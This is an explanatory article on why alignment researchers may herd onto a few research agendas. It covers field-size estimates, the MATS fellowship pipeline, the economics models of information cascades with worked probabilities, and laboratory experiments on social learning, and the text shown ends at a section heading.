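# Information cascades, social proof and deference as causes of herding in alignment research

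## What an alignment research agenda is and how researchers choose one

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems, including those too capable for people to check unaided, act on the goals and values people intend. The modern field grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a magazine article in Transformer, most academics dismissed the field as fringe until recently, and AI companies and nonprofits now do much of the work. The article also criticises the field for concentrating research in "a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely".

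Researchers may bunch on a few lines of work because they found that the evidence favours that work, or because they followed each other's choices. Bunching is therefore not necessarily a fault. Economists and sociologists have described several ways in which careful people who watch one another can crowd onto a poor option, but it is an open question how well any of these explanations fits alignment research.

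### What counts as an agenda

An agenda is a line of research with its own problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer, which people in the field call a theory of change. Interpretability researchers, for instance, study which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. People who work on evaluations ("evals") test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, such as skill with biological weapons or a readiness to deceive. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot check by themselves, for example by having two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. Theorists who study agents, in work often called agent foundations, try to define notions like agency and decision-making mathematically, and precisely enough to reason about very capable systems.

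An agenda differs from a topic in having a theory of change. Sparse coding, a branch of interpretability, breaks a model's internal activity into many simple components that a person can hopefully label. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* gives its theory of change as getting a principled decomposition of that activity and then using it to spot deception and other misbehaviour. Weak-to-strong generalization, a part of scalable oversight, uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, its researchers hope to find techniques that outperform today's training on human feedback, and then to track where those techniques fail as models improve.

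The boundaries between agendas are partly a matter of taste. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field by the group Arb Research, treats work as one agenda if it shares methods, aims, or merely a set of leaders and collaborators. Its agendas range from Anthropic's tightly organised work on circuits, the small working parts of a network, to "iterative alignment", the everyday adjustment of models by the labs' training teams. Iterative alignment has no leader, and its practitioners hardly think of it as an agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead divides research by function, starting with risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems.

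How finely the field is divided into agendas affects any claim about crowding. Interpretability looks crowded as a single agenda, but Arb Research splits it into fourteen, some of which have a couple of dozen people at most.

### How large the field is and where its people work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong, puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, growing by 21% a year and spread over 67 active organisations. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures are rough and probably low, because the author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and included only teams that work on safety full-time. Each new edition has also raised the estimates for earlier years, and one commenter inferred from the size of the revisions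 that the author was undercounting by 50% to 100%. The count depends at least as much on how the work is defined. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do iterative alignment alone, "in some sense".

The best source on how alignment research is spread across agendas is the database accompanying Arb Research's survey, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. The totals below are from its entries for the year to November 2025.

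| Group of agendas | Agendas | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time staff, selected agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and monitoring models from the outside | 25 | 222 | monitoring of written reasoning 10–100; unlearning of dangerous knowledge 10–50 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | reverse engineering 100–200; sparse coding 50–100 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | capability evals 100+; scheming evals 30–60 |
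| Theory | 9 | 65 | natural abstractions 1–10; learning-theoretic agenda 3 |
| Systems of many agents | 6 | 62 | theory for aligning multiple AIs 10 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | weak-to-strong generalization 2–20 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | guaranteed-safe AI 10–100 |

The eight theory agendas with staff estimates total 14 to 73 people, compared with 100 to 200 for reverse engineering alone. Agendas are also unevenly spread across problems. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*, 24 agendas bear on the difficulty of specifying human values, and six on corrigibility, the problem of building a system that accepts correction and shutdown.

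The totals may be inaccurate, partly because the same paper or person can appear under several agendas. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and concede that they mostly catch work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about, so they probably undercount theory. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in the survey, found its three outputs listed under titles that do not exist. But such errors would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap between reverse engineering and, say, the learning-theoretic agenda. The gap does not necessarily mean that researchers are poorly distributed, because one agenda may only be able to use three mathematicians at its present stage while another has room for a hundred engineers.

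### Why an agenda's worth is hard to observe

Much alignment work aims at AI systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers cannot yet test their methods on those systems and use stand-ins instead. In weak-to-strong generalization, for example, a small model supervising a larger one represents people supervising a machine that surpasses them. Researchers differ widely on how much such stand-ins are worth. Optimists expect methods that work on today's models to work on their successors with adjustments. Pessimists think that a system able to recognise and outwit its overseers poses a different problem, so success on anything weaker is almost no evidence. Experiments on current models cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether results from such experiments apply to more capable systems.

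An agenda's proxy can also differ from its goal. In sparse coding, the proxy is a set of components that a person can label, and the goal is catching a deceptive model. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 44 outputs for this agenda in a year, along with published critiques, one of which reports that the standard tool can "interpret" networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A team can do well on the proxy for a long time without knowing whether it is any closer to the goal. Supporters of the approach the review describes under *Pragmatic interpretability* have responded by giving up on complete reverse engineering and picking proxy tasks close to concrete safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals. This narrows the gap, but someone must still judge whether the task resembles the danger.

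Researchers may accept the same measurement but disagree about whether it shows progress. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, models have become better aligned as they became more capable, on several measures including compliance with their written specifications, but the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. A researcher who trusts those measures will see a method that works and needs more effort, while one who thinks the real danger lies in behaviour the measures miss will see little progress and rank the agendas behind that method lower.

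The choice is not arbitrary, because a careful reader can find errors in a theory of change and some results do count against an agenda. But the feedback is slow and open to dispute, while researchers can see straight away what other people have chosen.

### The route into the field

A newcomer usually starts by reading, much of it on LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum, where posts carry a vote score called karma, or in surveys like Arb Research's. These sources show popularity alongside content. Someone who opens Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety to find out what sparse coding is also sees that 50 to 100 people work on it and that its funders are "everyone, roughly". The row for agent foundations lists no funder. The review also includes theories of change and critiques, so newcomers can see reasons as well as headcounts.

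The next step is a training programme. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists courses, fellowships and residencies open to outsiders and stresses that their application windows are short. What a newcomer applies for therefore depends partly on what is open at the time. The best-documented programme is MATS, which places fellows with established researchers in Berkeley and London for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the programme received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%).

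Applicants to MATS choose among research directions that others have already selected. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors requested a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to accept 80. It planned to choose among the mentors by asking experts with a range of perspectives about the quality of their research directions. This selection can counter herding as easily as reinforce it. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS announced that it would move its portfolio away from "such a large interpretability dominance". Applicants in 2026 were also interested in several areas. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* counts 604 people who applied to at least one of eight interpretability streams, 699 who applied to at least one of eleven on dangerous-capability evaluations, and 627 who applied to at least one of thirteen on AI control and oversight. These groups overlap heavily, and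 the interpretability figure excludes the stream of Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and selects fellows separately.

Each MATS stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, so choosing a mentor largely means choosing an agenda. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes doing this from the outside in December 2026 by reading mentor pages, project by project, and making an educated guess at the theory of change behind each. Fellows' freedom to choose their work after admission varies by stream. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign the direction, a control researcher offers several projects and accepts pitches, and an agent foundations mentor expects to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week. In the largest joint stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood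 Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try them out before ranking them.

Fellows do not always get the agenda they wanted most. Of the 108 people who accepted a place, 37% joined their first-choice stream and 61% joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. A sixth of them had not listed the stream they joined as a preference, often because they had submitted no list. So a fair number of researchers begin their careers on an agenda because its mentor accepted them.

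Funding tends to come by the same route. In autumn 2026, a MATS fellow received a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026). Fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which about 80% of recent applicants received. Researchers who want independent grants have few funders to approach. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions employees of the leading labs, the OpenAI Foundation and a couple of wealthy individuals. Applicants can learn these funders' views mostly from their past grants.

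When newcomers then look for a job, they see vacancies and where earlier fellows went. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. When it surveyed alumni in 2025 about what they had gained from the programme, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people the programme helps, but it suggests that much of the benefit depends on being known to people already in the field. References also matter for selection for the programme, and MATS (2026) found that those from AI safety organisations predicted it best.

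### Herds and herding

A herd is a series of people who all make the same choice, whatever the cause. Herding is making the same choice as others because they made it. Counting researchers' choices can reveal a herd, but whether a researcher was herding depends on whether they would have chosen differently if the others had.

People entering the field can herd without copying one another. If most mentors with free places work on interpretability and evaluations, most fellows will end up there, including those who privately preferred something else. The MATS figures weakly suggest this effect, since 687 of the 2,203 applicants (about 31%) ticked the theory track, while theory accounts for about 8% of the outputs that Arb Research lists. The comparison is weak evidence because ticking a box takes almost no effort and applicants could tick several. Vacancies also don't explain why mentors, funders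 and lab managers created places in those areas. They may have weighed the evidence independently or taken cues from one another.

Six possible causes of herding need to be examined separately. A researcher may infer from other people's choices that they had good evidence, and an information cascade occurs when that inference outweighs whatever evidence each newcomer brings. Researchers may also treat votes and headcounts as signs of quality, which psychologists call social proof. They may defer to a prominent person or group instead of assessing an agenda themselves. Career incentives can favour following the crowd even for someone who thinks it is mistaken, since being wrong alone may harm a career more than being wrong with others. If people keep their doubts about a popular agenda to themselves, each of them may take the others' silence for conviction. In a community where nearly everyone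 talks to everyone else, an early result can reach the whole field before anybody has fairly tested the alternatives.

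## How an information cascade starts and why it can be wrong

Two economics papers showed in 1992 that a group can settle on the worse option even when its members together hold enough evidence to pick the better one. This can happen when every member reasonably takes other people's choices as a sign that they had good evidence.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named information cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In one of their examples, a journal referee who learns that another journal rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it too. A third referee who learns of both rejections should lean further towards rejection, even though the first rejection may have heavily influenced the second.

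### The model

Their simplest model can be restated as a choice about whether to join a research agenda. At the start, the agenda is equally likely to be promising or unpromising. Joining is worth 1 if the agenda is promising and 0 if it isn't, while staying out is worth one half. A researcher therefore joins if she thinks the agenda is more likely promising than not.

Each researcher has a private signal, which is evidence about the agenda that others cannot see, such as the result of a small experiment or a flaw she noticed while reading. The signal is either favourable or unfavourable, and it matches the truth with probability p, which is above one half and the same for everyone. Signals are independent, so one person's misleading signal does not make the next person's more likely to mislead.

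Researchers choose one at a time, in an order that nobody controls. Each sees all the earlier choices but none of the signals behind them. They all know how the model works and revise their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. If the evidence balances exactly, a researcher tosses a coin.

### The first four researchers

In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of work on the idea, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first researchers Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. Suppose p is 0.7, so each of them has a signal that is right 70% of the time.

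Ann has only her own signal to go on. She joins if it is favourable and stays out if it isn't, so everyone after her can tell what her signal was.

Suppose Ann joins. Bob then has two pieces of evidence, her decision and his own signal. If his signal is also favourable, he joins. If it is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Bob's joining is therefore weaker evidence than Ann's, because he may have had an unfavourable signal and joined because of the coin toss.

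Carol sees that Ann and Bob both joined. If the agenda is promising, Ann joins with probability 0.7 and Bob follows with probability 0.85 (0.7 for a favourable signal plus half of the remaining 0.3), so the probability that both join is 0.595. If it is unpromising, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.65, so the probability that both join is 0.195. Before she considers her own signal, Carol should think the agenda is about 75% likely to be promising. A favourable signal would raise this to 88% and an unfavourable one would lower it to 57%. Both are above one half, so she joins either way. She is in an information cascade because her best choice no longer depends on her private signal.

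If Carol has an unfavourable signal, the odds in favour of the agenda are (1 + p) to (2 − p), which favour joining for any p above one half, not just 0.7.

Dan can work out that Carol would have joined with either signal, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he joins too, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had both stayed out, everyone after them would have stayed out by the same reasoning, including people with favourable signals.

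If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol infers that their signals conflicted. She ignores both and relies on her own signal, as Ann did, which puts Dan in Bob's position. Each new pair starts a cascade unless its two members choose differently. As Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992, a newcomer doesn't need to know the order of the choices, only whether joiners or refusers are ahead and by how many. A cascade begins once the lead reaches two.

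### How often a cascade is wrong

If an agenda is promising, a wrong cascade starts when Ann and Bob both stay out. Ann stays out with probability 1 − p. Bob then stays out if his signal is unfavourable, which has probability 1 − p, or if it is favourable but the coin toss goes against joining, which has probability p/2. The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Similar steps give p(1 + p)/2 for a correct cascade and p(1 − p) for no cascade yet. When p is 0.7, these probabilities are 19.5%, 59.5% and 21% respectively.

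If no cascade has started, Carol and Dan face the same three chances, and so do the pairs after them. The eventual chance of a wrong cascade is therefore the chance that a pair starts a wrong one, divided by the chance that it starts any:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

This comes to about 25% when p is 0.7 and 37% when p is 0.6. The figures are the same for an unpromising agenda, except that the mistake is joining. The table compares them with the error rate of one researcher who uses only her own signal, and with that of a majority vote among 25 researchers who each follow their own signal without seeing each other's votes.

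| Accuracy of each signal (p) | One researcher alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | A majority of 25 independent votes is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

With p at 0.7, copying cuts a person's chance of error from 30% to 25%, but the group leaves nearly all of its evidence unused. If each person voted on their own evidence, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, and more voters would make it more reliable. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided that each is right more often than not. According to *Logical models of information cascades*, communication undermines the theorem because it makes people's choices depend on one another, and a group can end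 up voting unanimously for the wrong option.

Cascades also start early. With p at 0.7, the chance that no cascade has begun is 21% after two researchers, 4% after four and under 1% after six. On average, about two and a half researchers use their own signals before a cascade begins. Poor signals delay this only slightly. Even if each signal is barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten researchers is below 0.1%.

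The error rate depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. In a revised version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a researcher with balanced evidence follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin. Bob's choice then reveals his signal too, and a cascade is wrong only if two matching signals are wrong. With p at 0.7, that happens 16% of the time. The cascade still starts after fewer than four people on average and is still far less reliable than the vote.

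### If researchers could see each other's evidence

The problem arises because researchers see each other's choices but not the signals behind them. Suppose that the first two signals are favourable and the next three unfavourable. If only choices are visible, all five researchers join, and so does everyone after them. If the signals are visible too, Carol, the third researcher, still joins, because the evidence is two to one in favour. But Dan, the fourth, can see her unfavourable signal as well as his own, so he faces a tie and tosses a coin. The fifth researcher sees three unfavourable signals and two favourable ones, and stays out.

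When researchers can see each other's signals, evidence keeps accumulating and eventually outweighs any early signals that were misleading by chance. Researchers still all end up making the same choice, but it is almost certain to be the right one.

Bikhchandani and colleagues measure the loss by comparing how much researchers gain from seeing others' choices with how much they would gain from seeing others' signals. Seeing choices always brings less than half of the possible improvement over working alone, and only about 18% of it when p is 0.7.

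### Why followers add nothing and the first few decide

Once a cascade is under way, further choices carry no information, so an agenda that 200 people have joined may rest on the signals of two. Each follower makes the choice that is best for her, but it doesn't help those who choose after her. If Carol acted on an unfavourable signal, she would make a slightly worse bet for herself but give everyone after her new evidence.

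The outcome therefore depends heavily on the order in which people arrive. Suppose that, of four researchers, the first two have favourable signals and the last two have unfavourable ones. All four will join. If the two with unfavourable signals had come first, nobody would have joined, even though the group's evidence is the same.

A slightly better informed first mover can make the group less accurate. Suppose Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. When Bob's signal conflicts with Ann's, he now copies her instead of tossing a coin, because her signal is better, and everyone after him copies her too. The whole group is then only as accurate as Ann, at 71%, whereas it would reach 75% if her signal were no better than the rest. Everyone from Carol onwards would be better off if Ann were slightly less reliable than Bob, because then he would use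 his own signal.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ann fashion leaders, and they think the mechanism extends to science. Even most physicists can't examine the evidence for every major theory, so they have to accept other people's overall verdict. The economists therefore expect a theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its early champions. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, guarded against this kind of influence by having judges vote in reverse order of seniority, so that junior members would commit themselves before hearing their elders.

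### Why a cascade is easy to break

Everybody in a cascade knows that it rests on little evidence, even though it looks well supported from outside. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that one piece of public information can break a long-standing cascade, even if that information is weaker than a single person's private signal.

In the example with p at 0.7, Carol and all her successors think the agenda is 75% likely to be promising before they look at their own signals. Suppose someone then publishes a test of the agenda that is right only 60% of the time, and the result is unfavourable. The shared estimate falls to 67%. A researcher whose own signal is also unfavourable puts the chance at 47% and stays out, while one with a favourable signal still joins. Choices depend on private signals again, so later researchers can learn from them. An unfavourable result from even this weak test reverses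 about 62% of cascades onto an unpromising agenda, but only about 11% of those onto a promising one.

Regular public evidence helps even more. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if p is 0.75 and there is no public information, the group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people and 98% with ten. Private evidence could have a similar effect if it were occasionally overwhelming, since someone who had it would act on it instead of following the group.

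Public information always helps people who are already in a cascade, because their predecessors' choices no longer gave them any new information, but it can do harm if it arrives before the first choice. A noisy early result can start everyone copying at once, so that nobody's choice reveals their private signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that health authorities who publicise sketchy findings about diet may do more harm than good for this reason.

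A mere suspicion that circumstances have changed can also break a cascade. In one of their examples, after 100 people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the better option has become the worse one. If signals are right 90% of the time, the probability that the crowd reverses its behaviour is over 9%, so behaviour changes more often than circumstances do.

The economists cite hybrid corn in a New Mexico village as a possible real cascade. None of the 84 growers used it in 1945, but 60% did by 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This shows how quickly a popular choice can collapse, but it is weak evidence of a cascade, because growers who tried the corn and disliked it would have given it up even if they had never copied a neighbour.

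Fragility helps distinguish cascades from other kinds of herding. When people conform because the group punishes dissent or because they like to fit in, the pressure grows with the size of the crowd, but a cascade does not get stronger as more people join it. A herd that persists despite good public evidence against it probably has some other cause.

### Banerjee's version

Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In the paper's opening example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion is that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of the diners have private signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she falls back on general opinion and goes to A. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the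 third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. Everyone eats at A, though anybody who could see all the signals would be practically certain that B was better.

Banerjee's main model has a continuous range of options, of which exactly one is right and the rest are worth nothing, as if only one of very many possible research agendas worked. Some people have no signal and copy someone who seems to have one. A person with a signal may still abandon it once two others have chosen the same option. She keeps it if it matches an option that a predecessor has already chosen, because two signals would almost never coincide unless both were right.

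Let α be the chance that a person has a signal and β the chance that a signal is right. The probability that nobody ever finds the right option is then

(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)]

In Banerjee's model, if half of the people have signals and half of the signals are right, the chance that nobody picks the right option is one third, however large the population. If the same people chose without seeing each other, about a quarter of them would pick the right option. The model produces the one-third figure even though its tie-breaking rules were chosen to make herding as unlikely as possible.

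The two models describe different dangers for a research field. In the binary model, researchers crowd onto a bad agenda or neglect a good one that they all know about. In Banerjee's model, researchers may never take up the best agenda at all.

Banerjee had researchers partly in mind, and mentions academics who choose a topic because it is "hot". Academics are also rewarded for being first, which ought to discourage copying. In an extended version of the model, the first person to find the right option therefore gets a larger prize. If the prize is large enough, people follow their own signals for longer. But uninformed people still copy, and eventually so many people can choose one option that informed people join them. If the prize for being first is only slightly larger than the others, herding starts as early as before.

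Another remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices. They then have to use their own signals, and those who come later can learn from all of those signals. Banerjee shows that a large enough group does better this way.

Neither model would produce a cascade if people's choices fully revealed their evidence. If each person announced a numerical estimate and tried to make it as accurate as possible, every estimate would reflect that person's private signal, and in the version Banerjee describes the estimates would converge on the truth. The choice of whether to join an agenda reveals much less, because someone who joins with 57% confidence looks the same as someone who joins with 88%.

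### Why a cascade needs no bias

Everyone in these models reasons correctly. Carol doesn't crave approval, overrate the crowd or fear for her career. She may think that her own evidence counts against the agenda, and joining is still her best bet. Even careful people who know about groupthink would fall into a cascade under the conditions these models describe, so pointing out that alignment researchers are such people is a poor defence of the field.

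Some kinds of bias would even help. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss people who slightly overrate their own evidence. An overconfident Bob follows his own signal when he ought to toss a coin, so Carol can infer his signal from his choice. If everyone in Bob's position did this, the share of correct cascades would rise from 75% to 84% when p is 0.7. A field may therefore benefit from a few people who trust their own judgement more than they should.

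An agenda that wins through a cascade may still be good. With signals of this quality, a cascade is right about three times in four. The problem is that the field's confidence stops depending on what most of its members know.

### How the idea reached the alignment community

People on LessWrong were discussing cascades by March 2009, at first about votes on posts. In *Information cascades*, Johnicholas (2009) imagined a forum where 60% of posts are good and each reader's private judgement is wrong 20% of the time. The first reader likes a post and votes it up. The second thinks it's poor, but her judgement and the first vote cancel out, so she relies on the fact that most posts are good and votes it up too. Every later reader is in the same position. Johnicholas advised readers to vote according to their own judgement and to "broadcast novel evidence, not conclusions".

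Several commenters agreed about the advice but doubted that voting would produce a cascade. Voters gain nothing by guessing a post's true quality, so they can report what they think. One commenter, jimrandomh, argued that cascades are more likely when the signal is tied to another choice, such as which of two restaurants to eat at. Choosing a research agenda is more like choosing a restaurant than voting, because a researcher may spend years on the agenda and wants to be right. If she followed her own signal instead of the crowd, she would help the people after her but would be more likely to choose wrongly herself.

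Ten years later, LessWrong hosted a series of questions about cascades, with up to $800 in prizes for answers. Half of the money came through Metaculus AI, a forecasting platform, partly to help the AI safety and policy communities avoid cascades. Participants discussed how to extend the mathematics from yes-or-no choices to continuous estimates such as forecasts, and how a community might respond to cascades. One of the questions, *How large is the harm from info cascades*, lists bad career choices, mistaken research directions and misallocated grants among the possible harms.

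By then the community was using the term more loosely than the economists did. LessWrong's reference page *Information Cascades* defines a cascade as people updating on other people's beliefs in a way that can reinforce an opinion whether or not it is true. This definition would cover a group whose members give too much weight to each other's views, even if each member still uses some private evidence.

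The series's main example has the same looseness. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations among biomedical papers about a single claim and found that the claim had gained authority that the evidence did not support. Greenberg calls this an information cascade. But the causes included biased citation and outright invention, whereas the people in the 1992 models are honest and reason correctly. Better scholarship would have prevented much of what Greenberg found, but it would not help Carol and Dan, who need to see each other's evidence.

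In *Distribution of info-cascades across fields*, Bird Concept and Pace (2019) asked how common and how large cascades are in academia and similar communities. The question received two comments, neither of which gave an estimate.

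## Does the cascade model fit research?

The cascade model could fail to describe alignment research if people don't reason as it assumes, or if they choose agendas under conditions unlike the ones it assumes. Economists have tested the reasoning in laboratories since the 1990s, mostly on students who guess the contents of an urn for small sums. These experiments are better evidence about how people learn from one another than about how any particular field behaves, but they show which parts of the model are accurate when its conditions are met.

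### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt published the first such experiment in 1997. Six participants tried to guess which of two equally likely urns the experimenters had chosen. Each privately saw one ball, which indicated the correct urn two times in three. They then guessed in turn, after learning the earlier guesses. Cascades formed, as the model predicts. But participants whose own ball contradicted the cascade guessed the urn their ball indicated more than a quarter of the time.

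A sequence of six people is too short to show whether a cascade lasts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment at Caltech and UCLA with sequences of 20 or 40 people. In theory, nearly every sequence should have contained a single cascade that ran to the end.

| Accuracy of each signal | People in sequence | Sequences | Sequences with one unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Average length of a cascade |
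|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 people |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 people |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 people |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 people |

Cascades repeatedly formed and collapsed. About 84% of the people who broke a cascade had a signal against it, so the people after them could learn from the break. When a wrong cascade collapsed, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, while a correct cascade was followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time.

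Cascades were much more durable when signals were more accurate. In one extra session with signals that were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade. If alignment researchers have weak private evidence and behave like these students, popular agendas should rise and fall often. The comparison is loose, though, because a student who goes against the crowd risks perhaps a dollar, while a researcher may risk a year of work.

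Cascades broke because people trusted their own signals more than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments. These contained 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. To maximise her earnings, she should have done so whenever the odds exceeded 1 to 1.

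The bias is probably smaller than that. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel pointed out in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2012) that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. Using the true figures and a slightly different set of experiments, they found that participants switched to following others once their own signal was about 61% likely to be wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

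This stubbornness slightly hurts the individual but helps everyone who comes later, for the same reason that an overconfident Bob helps Carol. On this evidence alone, real groups should do better than the model predicts.

### Copying people who copied

Participants also make an error that harms the group. A careful observer should ignore most of the choices in a cascade, but Eyster and Rabin proposed that people treat each choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own evidence. Economists call this naive herding.

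The error greatly inflates confidence. In the earlier example, with signals that are right 70% of the time, a careful newcomer who sees ten researchers join an agenda thinks it is 75% likely to be promising, because only the first two choices were informative. A naive newcomer counts ten independent favourable signals and arrives at 99.98%. The weak public test that would break a careful group's cascade would hardly change her estimate.

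*Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether cascades are as fragile as the theory says, using 96 students in Strasbourg. In each round, nine participants guessed in turn, with signals that were right two thirds of the time. Up to seven others watched the same guesses but had signals that were right 80% of the time. The better-informed participants should always have followed their own signals, since a cascade rests on the evidence of one or two people. In the 107 cases where their signal contradicted a cascade, they broke with it only about a third of the time. They did so at least half the time when the majority was ahead by two or three guesses, but less than a sixth of the time when it was ahead by four or more.

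In half of the sessions, participants also reported how likely they thought each urn was. Their confidence kept rising as a cascade grew, staying close to what it would have been if everyone had followed their own signal.

Some of that confidence was reasonable. Since real participants sometimes break with a cascade, each one who follows it adds a little evidence in its favour. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012), in *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, allowed for this by working out which choice paid best given how people actually behaved. Participants still both herded naively and trusted their own signals too much, but they lost much more money by herding.

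The harm depends on who can see whom. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015) gave 168 students in London a task that needs only arithmetic. Each student privately received a number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 coin flips, and had to estimate the sum of her own number and all those received by earlier players. When students moved one at a time, the right method was to add their own number to the previous person's estimate, provided that everyone before had done the same. Three quarters did exactly this. On average, students earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

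In the other version, four students moved at once. Each student in the second group could see the four estimates from the first group and add them to her own number. A student in the third group therefore saw four totals that all contained the same four original numbers. To avoid counting those numbers four times, she had to add up the second group's estimates and subtract three times the sum of the first group's. Some students subtracted, but most did not subtract enough, so the estimates became far too extreme. On average, students would have earned more by ignoring their predecessors.

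Alignment research looks more like this second version. Members of a fellowship cohort choose at about the same time, after reading the same posts and looking at the same earlier cohorts. The next cohort then sees dozens of choices that may all rest on the same few pieces of evidence.

The evidence for naive herding is mixed. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues had people take turns stating their beliefs about a good's value, and found that participants' overconfidence in their own signals, not double-counting, explained the results. But Eyster and colleagues found that double-counting does only mild harm when people move one at a time, as these participants did. Double-counting probably matters most when many people copy the same sources at once.

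The Strasbourg results suggest that people can give too much weight to their own evidence when the crowd is small and too much to the crowd when it is large. When less-informed participants should in theory have abandoned their own signal, they did so 24% of the time if one option led by one guess, 64% if it led by two, and nearly always if it led by more than four. If a research field behaved this way, it would collect more independent evidence about a new agenda than the model predicts, but its researchers would be harder to dissuade once the agenda was popular.

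### Researchers publish their reasons

Alignment researchers publish papers, theories of change and critiques, and a wrong cascade should not last among people who can see each other's evidence.

But publishing evidence does not stop people from relying on each other's conclusions. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports an urn experiment with 606 participants, most of them in groups of eight. Everyone guessed 20 times about the same urn and received a new ball after each guess. Each ball's colour indicated the right answer 60% of the time. In one version, participants could see every ball drawn in their group. In another, they could also see everyone's earlier guesses. These guesses added no information, since they were based on balls that everyone could already see. Yet participants who saw them were right more often. They relied on other people's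 guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, which made it harder to tell which colour was ahead.

In the experiment, copying helped because someone else had done the counting. A researcher who can't work through forty papers on sparse coding may also benefit from adopting the conclusion of someone who has. The benefit disappears if the person she copies hasn't read them either, and she may be unable to tell. The experiment also suggests that people rely on others most when the public evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in alignment.

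The published record is also incomplete. Someone who spends two weeks on an agenda and comes to doubt it has useful evidence, but may never write it up. Researchers can read every paper on the agenda and still miss much of the case against it. So published reasons should weaken cascades much more when the reasons are easy to check than when they are difficult to check.

### Some researchers may have very strong evidence

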